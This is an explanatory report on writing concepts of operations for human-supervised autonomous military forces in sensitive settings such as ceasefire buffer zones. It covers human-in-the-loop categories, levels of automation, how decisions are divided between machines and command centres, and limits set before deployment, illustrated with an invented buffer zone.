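# Designing the concept of operations for human-supervised autonomous military forces in sensitive environments

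## What a concept of operations settles, and what makes an environment sensitive

A concept of operations sets out what a force is to achieve, how its parts will work together and who makes which decisions. Military staffs write one before an operation begins, and the detailed plan and the orders to individual units build on it. Who decides is especially important for a force of unmanned vehicles, sensors and weapon stations, because some of the choices that soldiers used to make on the spot are now made by machines or by people watching screens many kilometres away. Those people work in a command centre, where they monitor and direct the machines and judge what they report. An autonomous element of the force is a machine that carries out some of its functions without a person's input at the time.

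### The commander's concept and the engineer's

Two professions use the term "concept of operations" in related but different ways. For a commander, it is the outline of an operation. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's main planning manual, defines it as a "clear and concise statement of the course of action chosen by a commander" for a given mission. The staff first work out several courses of action, test them in a wargame and compare them, and the commander picks one or merges two. The concept then sets out that choice in a form other people can act on.

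A concept of operations has to state what the commander intends to accomplish and with what resources. It divides the operation into phases, from entry to hand-over, and gives the purpose of each phase and the conditions the force must reach in it. It shows how the parts of the force coordinate their actions over time, what each subordinate command must do, how supplies and replacements arrive, what risks the commander accepts and what happens if events do not go as planned. NATO also includes access to airspace and the radio spectrum, without which a drone stays on the ground. The concept also contains termination criteria, the conditions for ending the operation, which the political level sets. A force that watches a ceasefire line cannot end its work with a victory, so the government has to define when that work is finished.

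The commander sends the concept to the next headquarters up for approval. Meanwhile, the staff may begin the operation plan, which has the same structure and much more detail, but they cannot finish it until the concept is approved. Higher commanders can therefore object while the design is still short and quick to read.

For a systems engineer, a concept of operations describes how an organisation means to use a system. SEBoK's *Concept of Operations (ConOps) (glossary)*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, uses the definition in a 2011 international standard, which is a broad outline, in words and pictures, of an organisation's assumptions or intent about an operation or series of operations. The document usually describes the present situation and its problems, the people who will use the system, the modes in which it will run (including when parts of it have failed), the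 support it needs, and several scenarios from the user's point of view. Some engineers use "operational concept" for the account of a single system and "concept of operations" for that of the whole organisation.

An autonomous force needs both documents, and they must be consistent. For example, if the commander's concept depends on an officer being able to halt a ground vehicle within a few seconds, the engineer's scenario has to show the screen, radio link and brake that would make this possible. If nobody compares the two, the commander may make an officer responsible for something the equipment does not let the officer do.

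### Rules of engagement, tactics and specifications

Suppose a drone finds a man walking towards a fence at night. The concept of operations settles why the drone is there, who looks at its pictures and who decides what happens next. Rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when, where and how force may be used, determine whether anyone may fire a warning shot. NATO also applies them to acts that the other side could take as provocative, which may include flying low over the man's head. Staffs write the concept and request these rules at the same stage of planning, but as separate products, and governments may respond to the request with their own restrictions.

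Tactics are the methods a unit uses in an encounter, such as having the drone circle or hang back, or sending a second one to cover the far side of the fence. A local commander can change them overnight. A technical specification states measurable properties of equipment, such as the distance at which the camera must show a person clearly enough to tell a rifle from a rake. Even if the camera meets its specification, the concept of operations is bad if the images don't reach anyone with the authority to act on them.

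### Automation, autonomy, command and control

Automation means that a machine performs a set task in a set way, as a camera does when it sweeps the same arc every minute. Autonomy means that the machine chooses among possible actions based on what it senses, without human input at the time. No sharp line separates the two, and neither word describes a whole machine well. A drone, for example, may plan its own route around a storm and leave every other choice to its operator.

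Most of the argument is about weapons, and there too function matters more than appearance. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon starts an attack by itself when its sensors match a stored description of a target, so the person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons don't use artificial intelligence. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably already an autonomous weapon.

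NATO defines command as the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. It defines control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, with the responsibility for seeing that they carry out orders. *A Concept for Command and Control* (Leonhard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2010) describes control more mechanically, as the regulation of forces to fit the commander's intent. Software can do much of this regulation, such as keeping drones from colliding or sending a vehicle round a flooded track, but it cannot hold command, which belongs to a person by law and by rank.

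Command and control, as Leonhard and colleagues describe it, includes not just a computer network but all the people, training, doctrine, equipment, buildings and handling of information that a commander needs to conduct operations. They recall the rescue after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the storm had destroyed or disrupted most communications and the US Coast Guard and the Louisiana National Guard ran separate efforts. The crews were skilled, but confusion at higher levels still hampered them. In another of their cases, an army captain outside an Iraqi village in 2007 could radio his superiors, his platoons and his artillery, but not the people he needed that morning, who were local sheikhs, a translator, the mullah and a team of visiting medical interns. A command centre that watches farmland between two armies is likely to have the same trouble, because the person who could explain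 a strange light in a field is often a neighbour with a telephone.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding about it and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

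| Position of the human | How force comes to be used | US category |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon engages only a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has selected | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The weapon selects and engages targets; a person watches and can stop it | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The weapon selects and engages targets; nobody approves or supervises at the time | Autonomous |

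The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is unclear. The category includes a missile that steers itself after launch, provided that a person chose its target, and the person may choose a group of targets. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones hunt them down one by one. The directive does not make clear whether the original choice still covers each tank. In this report, having a human in the loop means that the system uses force only after a person approves that use. This stricter meaning is safer where a wrong shot could restart a war.

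Even the strict meaning covers both initiating an action and approving one that a machine proposes, which are different jobs. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes present practice as "human in the loop" because a human initiates actions, and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A common arrangement falls between the two, in which the machine proposes an action and a person approves it. A person who initiates an action has looked for a reason to act, while one who approves a proposal is checking the machine's work with whatever it has put on the screen.

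A weapon's position on the table also depends partly on how people choose to use it. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US arms company, which has marketed them with an operator on the loop. The drones can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that in the field the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. This is the manufacturer's own account, so it proves little about any particular strike, but it shows that one machine can belong in two rows of the table. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, raises the opposite worry. Its maker says a person operates it throughout, and disputes the conclusion some analysts drew from a United Nations report that it had attacked in Libya without any data link to an operator. Because the equipment alone does not determine the human position, a concept of operations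 has to fix that position both as an order and as a technical limit.

In the US scheme, then, "human-supervised" means on the loop. The phrase is broader when applied to a whole force, because people may supervise on the loop while drones choose their own routes and cameras their own angles, yet be in the loop for every use of force. Such a force is human-supervised if a person with authority watches its autonomous functions and can intervene in them. The concept of operations has to specify that person's position for each function. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives a further reason to do so. It argues that the software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system. On that view, a gun that only a person can fire does not by itself show that people are in control, since software may have chosen what the person sees.

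There is no international definition of "supervised" to adopt. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding. Two months earlier, the United States and Russia had secured the removal of several clauses from the draft, including one that would have required a person to verify targets identified by artificial intelligence, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Washington Post. The American categories are also under review. Allies who plan together therefore cannot assume that they mean the same thing by "supervised" and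 have to define it in the concept of operations.

### Four properties of a sensitive environment

A sensitive environment is a place where a small error has large human, legal or political consequences. Four properties make a place sensitive, and many places have more than one.

Civilians may be present, as may people whose status nobody can determine from a distance. In the United Nations buffer zone in Cyprus, for example, farmers work their fields and villages stand between the two sides' lines. The law of war requires a force to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and A News notes that this involves more than identifying a target. A 2018 US government paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, argues that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and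 with less danger to civilians. That may well be true for a tank in open country, but accuracy helps less when it is unclear what the target is, because a precise weapon will also hit a farmer whose long-handled tool was mistaken for a rifle.

In other places an agreement restricts who and what may be there. The best-known case is the Korean demilitarised zone, which the 1953 armistice created. An unarmed vehicle that strays across a line, or a drone of a type the agreement does not allow, can violate such an agreement without a shot being fired, and the other side may respond to the error as a violation.

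An environment is also sensitive if an incident there can restart or widen fighting. In Kashmir, which the Line of Control divides between India and Pakistan, gunmen killed 26 people near the town of Pahalgam in April 2025, and about two weeks later the two nuclear-armed states were exchanging missile and drone strikes. In such a place, the designer has to consider how an act will look to people across the line, who cannot see the command centre's screens and may assume that a malfunction was ordered. Leonhard and colleagues complained in 2010 that military thinkers had come to worship speed at the expense of understanding. According to NDTV, the new US targeting doctrine still gives speed as a reason why completely autonomous systems may become necessary. That is a good reason when missiles are incoming, but along a quiet ceasefire line, a fast response to an incident that nobody yet understands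 may start fighting.

The last property is the presence of hazardous infrastructure. Russian forces took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022, and the front line settled within artillery range of it. Even a reactor that has shut down needs electricity to cool its fuel, so a drone that falls on a power line can do harm without touching the reactor building. Near such a plant, the designer has to consider where every missed shot and failed aircraft would come down, even if the force identifies its targets correctly.

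These are also places where commanders want unmanned forces, for practical reasons. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026), a brief by Michael Bosack for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites the size of demilitarised zones and the natural and man-made hazards of their terrain. The Korean zone is 240 km long and 4 km wide, or 960 square kilometres. Where people cannot patrol, the parties resort to responding to incidents after someone reports them. Drones and cameras let the parties look for trouble before it grows, and South Korea's government wants to use them this way.

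Manpower is another reason to use machines. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one soldier at a lookout post around the clock takes four soldiers working 42-hour weeks, with no allowance for illness or leave. Machines can also keep soldiers away from minefields and snipers. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026, lists lower cost and less risk to aircrews as attractions of unmanned systems, though its evidence comes from the war in Ukraine and not from monitoring a truce.

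These gains come with drawbacks. A camera on a mast cannot call out to a farmer and hear an answer, as a sentry can. Cheap machines may also make both sides less cautious. One commander may send a drone where he would never send a patrol, and the other may shoot it down because nobody will die. GCSP lists legal, moral, technological, practical and security dilemmas, and warns that careless use of these systems could add to the tension they are meant to reduce. Bosack thinks these problems can be solved with deliberate steps.

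### An invented buffer zone

The calculations need a place with known numbers, and the one used throughout is invented. It represents no real border and no real force.

A 40 km buffer zone separates two armies. Fixed cameras, unarmed drones and unarmed ground vehicles watch it. It also has a few armed stations, which only people can fire. The cameras, drones and vehicles can do some of their work without real-time human input. They send alerts (reports that something needs a person's attention) to a local command centre, where three reviewers and a duty officer work. A national headquarters sits above the local centre.

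## How decisions are divided between machines and command centres

Even a minor incident in the buffer zone involves nine decisions. Suppose a fixed camera picks up a warm shape in a field at two in the morning. Software or a person has to decide whether the shape is worth noticing (detect) and whether the shape behind the hedge ten seconds later is the same one (track). They then decide whether it is a dog, a vehicle or a person, and whether a person is carrying anything (classify). If it is a man, they have to decide what he is doing there (judge intent), since he may be a farmer moving an irrigation pipe, a smuggler, a deserter or a scout. The next three decisions are whether to warn him with a light or loudspeaker, block his way with a ground vehicle, or use force. Afterwards somebody has to assess the result, including whether anyone is hurt and how soldiers on both sides have reacted,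 and decide when to withdraw the machines.

Mistakes at some steps in this sequence do far more harm than at others. If the camera reports a dog, a reviewer loses a minute, but if an armed station fires on a farmer, the ceasefire may end. Mistakes also affect later decisions. Once someone has wrongly classified the man as armed, hostile intent looks more likely and a warning shot more reasonable. Doing nothing is also a decision, and a bad one if he is walking towards a minefield.

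### A level of automation for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to choose which system functions to automate and how far. It splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The designer sets the level of automation for each stage separately, so a machine may do nearly everything at one stage and almost nothing at the next.

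The levels come from a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person does all the work. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, then narrows them down, then recommends one. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person stops it within a set time. Above that it acts first and informs people afterwards, or only if they ask, and at level 10 it ignores them.

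Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the reviewer does not respond. Level 5 requires consent, so the machine acts only after a person approves. Level 6 gives the person a veto, and the action goes ahead unless they refuse in time. If the reviewer is away or the radio link has dropped, the ground vehicle stays where it is under consent but drives out across the track under a veto. A designer who chooses a veto therefore accepts in advance that the machine will carry out any action nobody reviews in time.

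In the buffer zone, detecting and tracking are mostly ways of gathering information, while classifying and judging intent are forms of analysis. The choice of action is whether to warn, block, fire or withdraw, and assessing the result starts the gathering and analysis again. Machines can carry out much of the chosen action without taking authority from anyone. For example, once the duty officer has ordered a vehicle to block a track, software can plan the route, steer round a ditch and park.

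The levels can differ even within one small task. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 people with experience of unmanned aircraft and boats, and illustrated the levels with the task of spotting abnormal instrument readings on an aircraft. At the lowest level, the operator watches the gauges. At the next, software flags every abnormal reading and the operator sorts them. The software may instead pick out a few readings for the operator to approve or dismiss, which is close to consent. It may also decide which readings matter and give the operator limited time to dismiss them, which is close to a veto. At the highest level, the operator has no say.

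Thirteen of these experts, all from one commercial drone company, then divided an operator's tasks between people and software as they would want them divided in about 20 years. They gave software much of the detecting and assessing, and kept people more involved in choosing what to do, particularly as events became more critical. Their division fits the idea of separate levels but is weak evidence about where to set them, because the interviewers had told the group that a human supervisor would always be critical and had suggested the seriousness of failure as a criterion.

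*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) gives firmer support from an experiment. Pilots worked by hand, with full automation, or with a computer that located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were highest when pilots worked by hand, and pilots responded faster to what they were monitoring when the task was divided than when it was fully automated. Keeping the final decision may have kept them attentive. It is unclear whether it would do the same for a reviewer who has seen only false alarms, such as foxes, for six hours.

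### Why one level for a whole force says too little

A single grade of autonomy, such as "level 6", leaves out too much to describe even one weapon, let alone a whole force. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but does not choose its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but none of its other functions is autonomous. Describing both as "partly autonomous" does not show whether a person or a motion detector picked the target.

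Averages have the same fault. Here are two imaginary forces with a score out of ten for each stage.

| | Gather | Analyse | Choose | Carry out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Force B | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

In Force A, machines find and identify things, people choose what to do, and the machines act once a person approves. In Force B, people interpret the pictures, then software decides whether to shoot and carries out that decision. The two forces have the same average automation score, but few commanders would want Force B on a ceasefire line. The average is also not a proper measurement, because nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 on the scale is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

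The US Defense Science Board task force behind *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy". Its co-chairs called them counter-productive because they concentrated on the computer and neglected how computer and operator work together. The levels also wrongly implied that a designer could fix a vehicle at one level for an entire mission. The task force wanted designers to state which mental work falls to people and which to computers, and to let this division vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command. In the task force's briefing slides, the Board told the Department of Defense to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people had taken his level descriptions more seriously than expected.

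The board's criticism applies most strongly to a grade for a whole vehicle or force. It applies less to separate levels for each stage, provided that the concept of operations also states when those levels change and who may change them.

### Four tests for placing a decision

Some decisions do not need to be divided. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety for instance, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, people and machines have to share the work. The review applies these questions to whole systems, but they also suit single decisions. Complete automation is both mandatory and achievable for keeping two drones from colliding over the zone, because people react too slowly and software can do it. It is neither mandatory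 nor achievable for judging whether a man at a fence is lost.

The designer can apply four tests to decisions that fall between these extremes. The first is whether the force can undo the decision. It can turn a camera back or move a parked vehicle, but it cannot recall a bullet. Some acts have political effects that remain after the force has physically reversed them. For example, a drone that crosses the line for ten seconds can return, but the other army will already have filmed the crossing.

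Another test is how long the decision can wait before it no longer matters. If there are only seconds, that favours leaving it to a machine. Minutes are enough for the local centre to decide, and hours are enough for the national headquarters. Time pressure is easy to exaggerate in an unmanned force. A warship's crew may die waiting for permission to respond to a missile attack, but a ground vehicle under attack has nobody in it, so waiting may mean losing only the vehicle.

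Who should decide also depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. A sensor can reliably detect that a shape is warm. Telling whether a man kneeling beside a path is laying a mine or tying his boot requires knowing who he is, what day it is and what happened there last week, and the image shows little of this. Ambiguous cases should go to whoever can get the missing facts. This is often the local centre, which can telephone the village, rather than headquarters, which has more authority but knows less about the area.

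The last test is how far a decision's consequences reach. Some consequences are local, while others affect the opposing army, ceasefire talks or relations between governments. Whoever makes the decision should have authority over everything it may affect, or be required to ask someone who does.

Published criteria overlap with these tests. Cook and Smallman gave their experts four criteria: the knowledge a task requires, its dependence on context, the workload and the seriousness of failure. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, propose fitting the partnership between people and AI to how complex the task is, how much time is available and how certain the information is. Neither list has separate criteria for reversibility and political reach, which matter more on a ceasefire line than in most drone flying.

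The tests can conflict, so the designer has to apply them in order. Irreversibility and reach determine the lowest level that may make a decision. If the situation is ambiguous, the decision may then move to a level with better information, but never below that minimum. Last, the designer checks whether the chosen level can respond soon enough. If it cannot, the worst remedy is to give an irreversible decision to a faster machine. The force can instead take a reversible step to gain time, such as switching on a light and backing the vehicle away. Headquarters can also decide in advance what the local centre may do in a defined case, or the force can accept that it will sometimes not act.

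### The decisions in the buffer zone

Several decisions in this table appear in more than one column because the tests have different results for different versions of the same act. A dash means the level has no part in the decision.

| Decision | Machine alone | Machine subject to veto | Local centre | National headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reports moving shapes | – | Changes a camera's sensitivity | – |
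| Track | Follows a shape with fixed cameras | Sends a drone for a closer look in the middle of the zone | Sends a drone close to either army's line | – |
| Classify | Labels animals, people and vehicles | – | Decides whether a person is armed | – |
| Judge intent | – | – | Decides what a person or group is doing | Decides whether several incidents form a deliberate move |
| Warn | – | Plays a recorded message near a marked minefield | Gives any other warning on the spot | Warns the other government |
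| Block | – | – | Parks an unarmed vehicle across a track | Closes a crossing |
| Use force | – | – | Fires to stop an imminent attack on people, if headquarters has allowed this in advance | Authorises any other use |
| Assess the result | Keeps recording | – | Checks for injuries and sends help | Judges the other side's reaction |
| Withdraw | Returns with a low battery or a fault | Moves a vehicle back from a growing crowd | Removes machines from one stretch | Ends the watch over part of the zone |

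All four tests support letting the machine play the recorded message near the minefield. The force can apologise for a mistaken warning, the danger may be less than a minute away, the map leaves little doubt about the hazard, and the effects normally stay in the field. If the message had to wait for a busy reviewer, someone could die. The veto is still useful, because a reviewer may know that a patrol resting nearby would mistake a loud voice in the dark for an ambush. If the people on the screen are soldiers, the local centre decides, because the message could sound like a threat.

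The use of force, by contrast, is irreversible, may lead to war, and usually has to be decided on ambiguous evidence. These are all reasons for the national headquarters to decide. The only objection is delay, for example when gunmen are attacking a village and the headquarters would need two hours to reply. The headquarters therefore makes part of the decision in advance, through the rules of engagement, and the duty officer makes the rest at the time. The machine columns are empty because only people can fire the armed stations.

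Withdrawal is often harmless. In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed automatic return after a loss of communications among the proven functions that US forces used too little. But if a force removes its cameras from a whole stretch, nobody is watching it, and the army opposite may wonder what is being hidden from it. Larger withdrawals therefore belong further to the right in the table.

Detection, too, involves more authority than its place in the table suggests. If a camera's software does not report a shape, no person can judge it or exercise a veto. The table therefore leaves the sensitivity setting to the local centre, even though the machine detects alone.

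A table like this applies to one phase of an operation. After a shooting elsewhere on the line, for instance, the headquarters may take over decisions about drone flights near either army and return them to the local centre a week later. If the concept of operations does not state how such a change takes effect, the reviewers on the night shift may keep using the old table.

### Three loops at three speeds

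The levels also work at different speeds. A camera's software senses and adjusts in seconds. The local centre takes minutes to look at an alert, compare it with other cameras, telephone someone and decide what to do. The national headquarters takes hours, because it may need to consult lawyers, diplomats and ministers. The software acts within limits the local centre has set, and the local centre acts within limits from headquarters.

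Machines send alerts to the local centre. A useful alert contains the picture, the software's label and confidence level, and what the machine is already doing. The local centre refers decisions that it may not or should not make to headquarters. Each referral should include a question that someone can answer, the latest time an answer would help, and what the force will do if none comes. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a related rule in the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should end it or request more input.

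Orders and limits go in the other direction. An order from the local centre might send a drone to a particular field. A limit restricts what the drone may do on the way, such as how low it may fly or how close it may come to people. The headquarters passes down the task, the rules of engagement and any decisions it reserves.

Cameras and reviewers work faster than headquarters, so a permission can be dangerously out of date by the time it arrives. If headquarters takes two hours to answer, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each review could complete 24 in that time, and a camera that runs its cycle once a second would complete 7,200 cycles. When permission to block a track arrives, the suspicious man may have gone home and a shepherd may be standing there. Permissions therefore need conditions and an expiry time. Headquarters can also state its purpose and limits and let the local centre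 choose when to act, which armies call mission command.

More autonomy makes coordination between levels of command harder. According to the Defense Science Board's slides, as individual machines and roles gain autonomy, the critical problems move to the relationships across roles and levels. Madison and colleagues give an example from Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, in a battle without autonomous weapons. Scattered Marine units and their air support relied on radio without briefing each other face to face, and an American A-10 attacked Marines by mistake. Armies try to prevent such confusion with confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. Software cannot usefully do this, but staff can replay recent recordings under the next mission's limits and check whether the machines would do what the commander meant.

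John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Each of the buffer zone's loops has this form, and Boyd's steps roughly match the four stages of automation. Firlej and Taeihagh use Boyd's steps to gauge how much a machine does without people, and note that its autonomy may differ from step to step. The match is weakest at orienting, which for Boyd drew on a person's culture and experience, while software mostly compares sensor data with patterns it has learned or stored. A force watching a ceasefire should not adopt the conclusion many of Boyd's readers draw, that the side with the faster loop wins, because it is a lesson from combat.

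### The human work that automation creates

Designers have been dividing work between people and machines by their strengths since at least 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that compared the two. He rated machines higher for speed, repetition and calculation, and people higher for judgement and improvisation. Later writers called such comparisons MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". They are easy to use and mostly sensible, and in the late 1990s they were still the method designers used most. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the approach was biased from the beginning, because it sought to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared with.

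Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that lists of what people and machines each do better cannot improve coordination between them. Automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, but the lists assume that a machine can take over a task and leave the remaining work unchanged. They would stop refining the lists and ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

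In the buffer zone, a sentry who walked the fence every day learned what normal looked like and came to know who worked the fields. A reviewer in the command centre loses that daily practice because he sees mainly what the software reports. He also has jobs the sentry never had, such as working out why a camera has sent the same alert nine times, remembering which drone is flying its own route and telling the next shift which labels to distrust.

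Cook and Smallman found plenty of this extra work among drone crews. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper received an alert when the aircraft was away from its assigned altitude, but had to search several other screens to find the cause. The aircraft might be in a mode that put speed first, in which case it would correct itself, or a lever in the control station might not be fully forward, in which case it would not. Operators also wrote starting values on their displays in marker pen, and one said it felt as though 90% of training went into work-arounds. A plan for dividing tasks would be unlikely to include any of this.

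The allocation table for the buffer zone is partly open to the same criticism. Its four tests concern the decision and its consequences, so they do not depend on comparing human and machine skills. But the table still treats each decision as the same whether a machine or a command centre makes it. For example, it assigns judgements of intent to the local centre. If the reviewer there sees only a small picture labelled "person, possibly armed", the software has already done most of the judging. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a statement in which US diplomats made a similar point, that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

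Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it two years before Dekker and Woods made the same point. It remains in dispute whether a designer can predict the changes well enough to plan for them.

One response is dynamic allocation, in which work moves between people and machines as conditions change. On a quiet night the reviewers could classify some shapes by hand to keep in practice, and in a busy hour they could leave the tracking to software. This addresses some of the lost skill and uneven workload, but it adds the task of keeping track of who is doing what. In a sensitive environment, it would be safer to let a machine hand a decision back to people by itself, holding still until someone takes it, but to let it take on a decision only when the duty officer orders it to. The screen should show the current division at all times.

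The other reply is to design for teamwork from the start and treat the allocation of functions as only one part of the design. Much recent research on human-autonomy teaming does this. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) considers the division of functions alongside trust, transparency, a shared picture of the situation and ethics. In its framework, people keep responsibility for the mission and the high-level decisions, machines process data and carry out assigned tasks, and information flows both ways. This answers Dekker and Woods in principle, but the framework is drawn from a literature review, and the paper still lists trust, the explanation of AI outputs and operators' mental workload among the open problems.

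Madison and colleagues also want partnerships that adapt to the situation, but they warn that teamwork itself could leave people merely supervising outputs they do not understand well enough to challenge, as AI systems process more information and generate more of the options. A friendly interface could hasten this, because a reviewer who finds the software pleasant to use has less reason to question it.

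Researchers largely accept Dekker and Woods's point that dividing tasks between people and machines is not enough, but they have not found a reliable way to predict how a particular team will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes, in which human factors models did little to predict the results. Although industrial control rooms differ from ceasefire lines, both have trained operators, long quiet periods and sudden trouble, so the finding is hard to dismiss.

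A designer can still use the allocation table as a first draft and write beside each machine entry the human job it creates. The recorded minefield warning, for instance, puts a countdown on a screen that one of three reviewers has to notice while the other two may be busy with alerts. If the reviewers regularly miss the countdown in rehearsal, they have no effective veto, and the designer must either free someone to watch it or admit that the machine gives the warning alone.

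## Limits set before the force is deployed

If reviewers will be too busy to use a veto, people can rule out most of what a machine might do before it is deployed, and software can then apply those limits. For example, if headquarters bars drones from flying within 300 m of either army's line, the software enforces the ban, and no reviewer has to notice that a drone is about to cross the line.

### What a limit can decide

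A commander can limit where and for how long a machine works, what it may act on, how often it may act and what effect it may have. The commander can also set conditions under which the machine stops and refers the decision to a person.

Some of these limits are more dependable than others because the software needs different information to apply each one. A drone needs its position to stay inside an area, a clock to keep to a time limit, and only a counter to keep to a maximum number of actions. A limit on target type is much harder to apply because the software has to recognise what is in front of the camera. A gun restricted to tracked military vehicles could still fire at a farmer driving a tracked harvester. The designer should therefore set the area, duration and number of actions so that the machine can do little harm even if it badly misidentifies its targets.

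Armed forces have relied on such limits for decades. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo at passing submarines but ignored surface ships. Nobody approved the launch, but engineers had already set the type of target and the navy had chosen where to lay the mine. Another American weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, was designed to search for ground vehicles by itself, and it passed its tests but never entered service. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, attributes this to leaders' fear of unintended attacks, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

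Limits also have to work together. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second covers 18 km in 20 minutes, nearly half the length of the 40 km buffer zone, so a 20-minute limit alone does little to restrict where it goes. If the drone must also stay within 500 m of the place where a camera first detected something, it is confined to less than one square kilometre.

### A set of limits for the buffer zone

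These limits would fit on one page of orders. The numbers are invented, like the zone.

| Kind | Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Drones and vehicles stay at least 300 m from either army's line, unless the duty officer orders a particular trip | A navigation fault or a gust of wind becomes a border violation |
| Area and duration | A drone sent for a closer look stays within 500 m of the first sighting and leaves after 20 minutes | A drone follows a farmer home and hovers over his village |
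| Target type | The recorded minefield message is only for people on foot within 100 m of a marked minefield | A loudspeaker frightens people off their own fields |
| Effect | Without an order, no machine touches a person, chases one or blocks the way | A vehicle corners a frightened man against a fence |
| Number | A loudspeaker plays its message at most three times an hour, then refers the decision | A faulty sensor sets off the message all night |
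| Number | At most two vehicles move at once in each 5 km stretch, and at most four in the whole zone | Routine movements look like the start of an attack |
| Effect and duration | An armed station stays locked until the duty officer unlocks it, and locks again after five minutes | A station stays ready to fire after the emergency is over |
| Referral | A machine holds or backs away, and refers the decision, if it detects soldiers, a weapon or more than five people, or if two limits conflict | Software treats an unfamiliar event as a familiar one |

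The 300 m has to allow for several errors at once. Suppose a drone's position may be wrong by 30 m, its software needs two seconds to notice that it has gone too far, and the drone needs another 60 m to turn round. At 15 metres per second, the two-second delay adds 30 m, for a total of 120 m. That leaves 180 m, or 12 seconds of flight. Nobody in the command centre could see the problem, understand it and respond in that time, so the drone's own software has to enforce the limit.

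The limits on number deal with faults that repeat or spread. A sensor that wrongly triggered the minefield message every 30 seconds would produce 120 messages an hour. But the fourth person to approach the mines in an hour may be in real danger, so after the third message the loudspeaker refers the decision instead of falling silent. The vehicles need two limits because the zone has eight stretches of 5 km. With only the local limit, 16 vehicles could set off at once, which the army opposite might reasonably find suspicious.

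Every limit also has a drawback. A drone may not take a closer look without an order anywhere in the two strips, which are each 300 m wide and 40 km long and total 24 square kilometres. A smuggler who learns the rule will walk there. Headquarters may accept this if fixed cameras cover the strips, because a drone over an army's trenches could do more harm than a missed smuggler.

Commanders must set limits within the law and national policy. The ceasefire agreement may already forbid certain machines or bar the force from certain places, and software can enforce a limit only if its sensors can measure what the limit depends on.

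### What people can judge beforehand under the law

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. People can meet some of these duties more fully than others before an operation.

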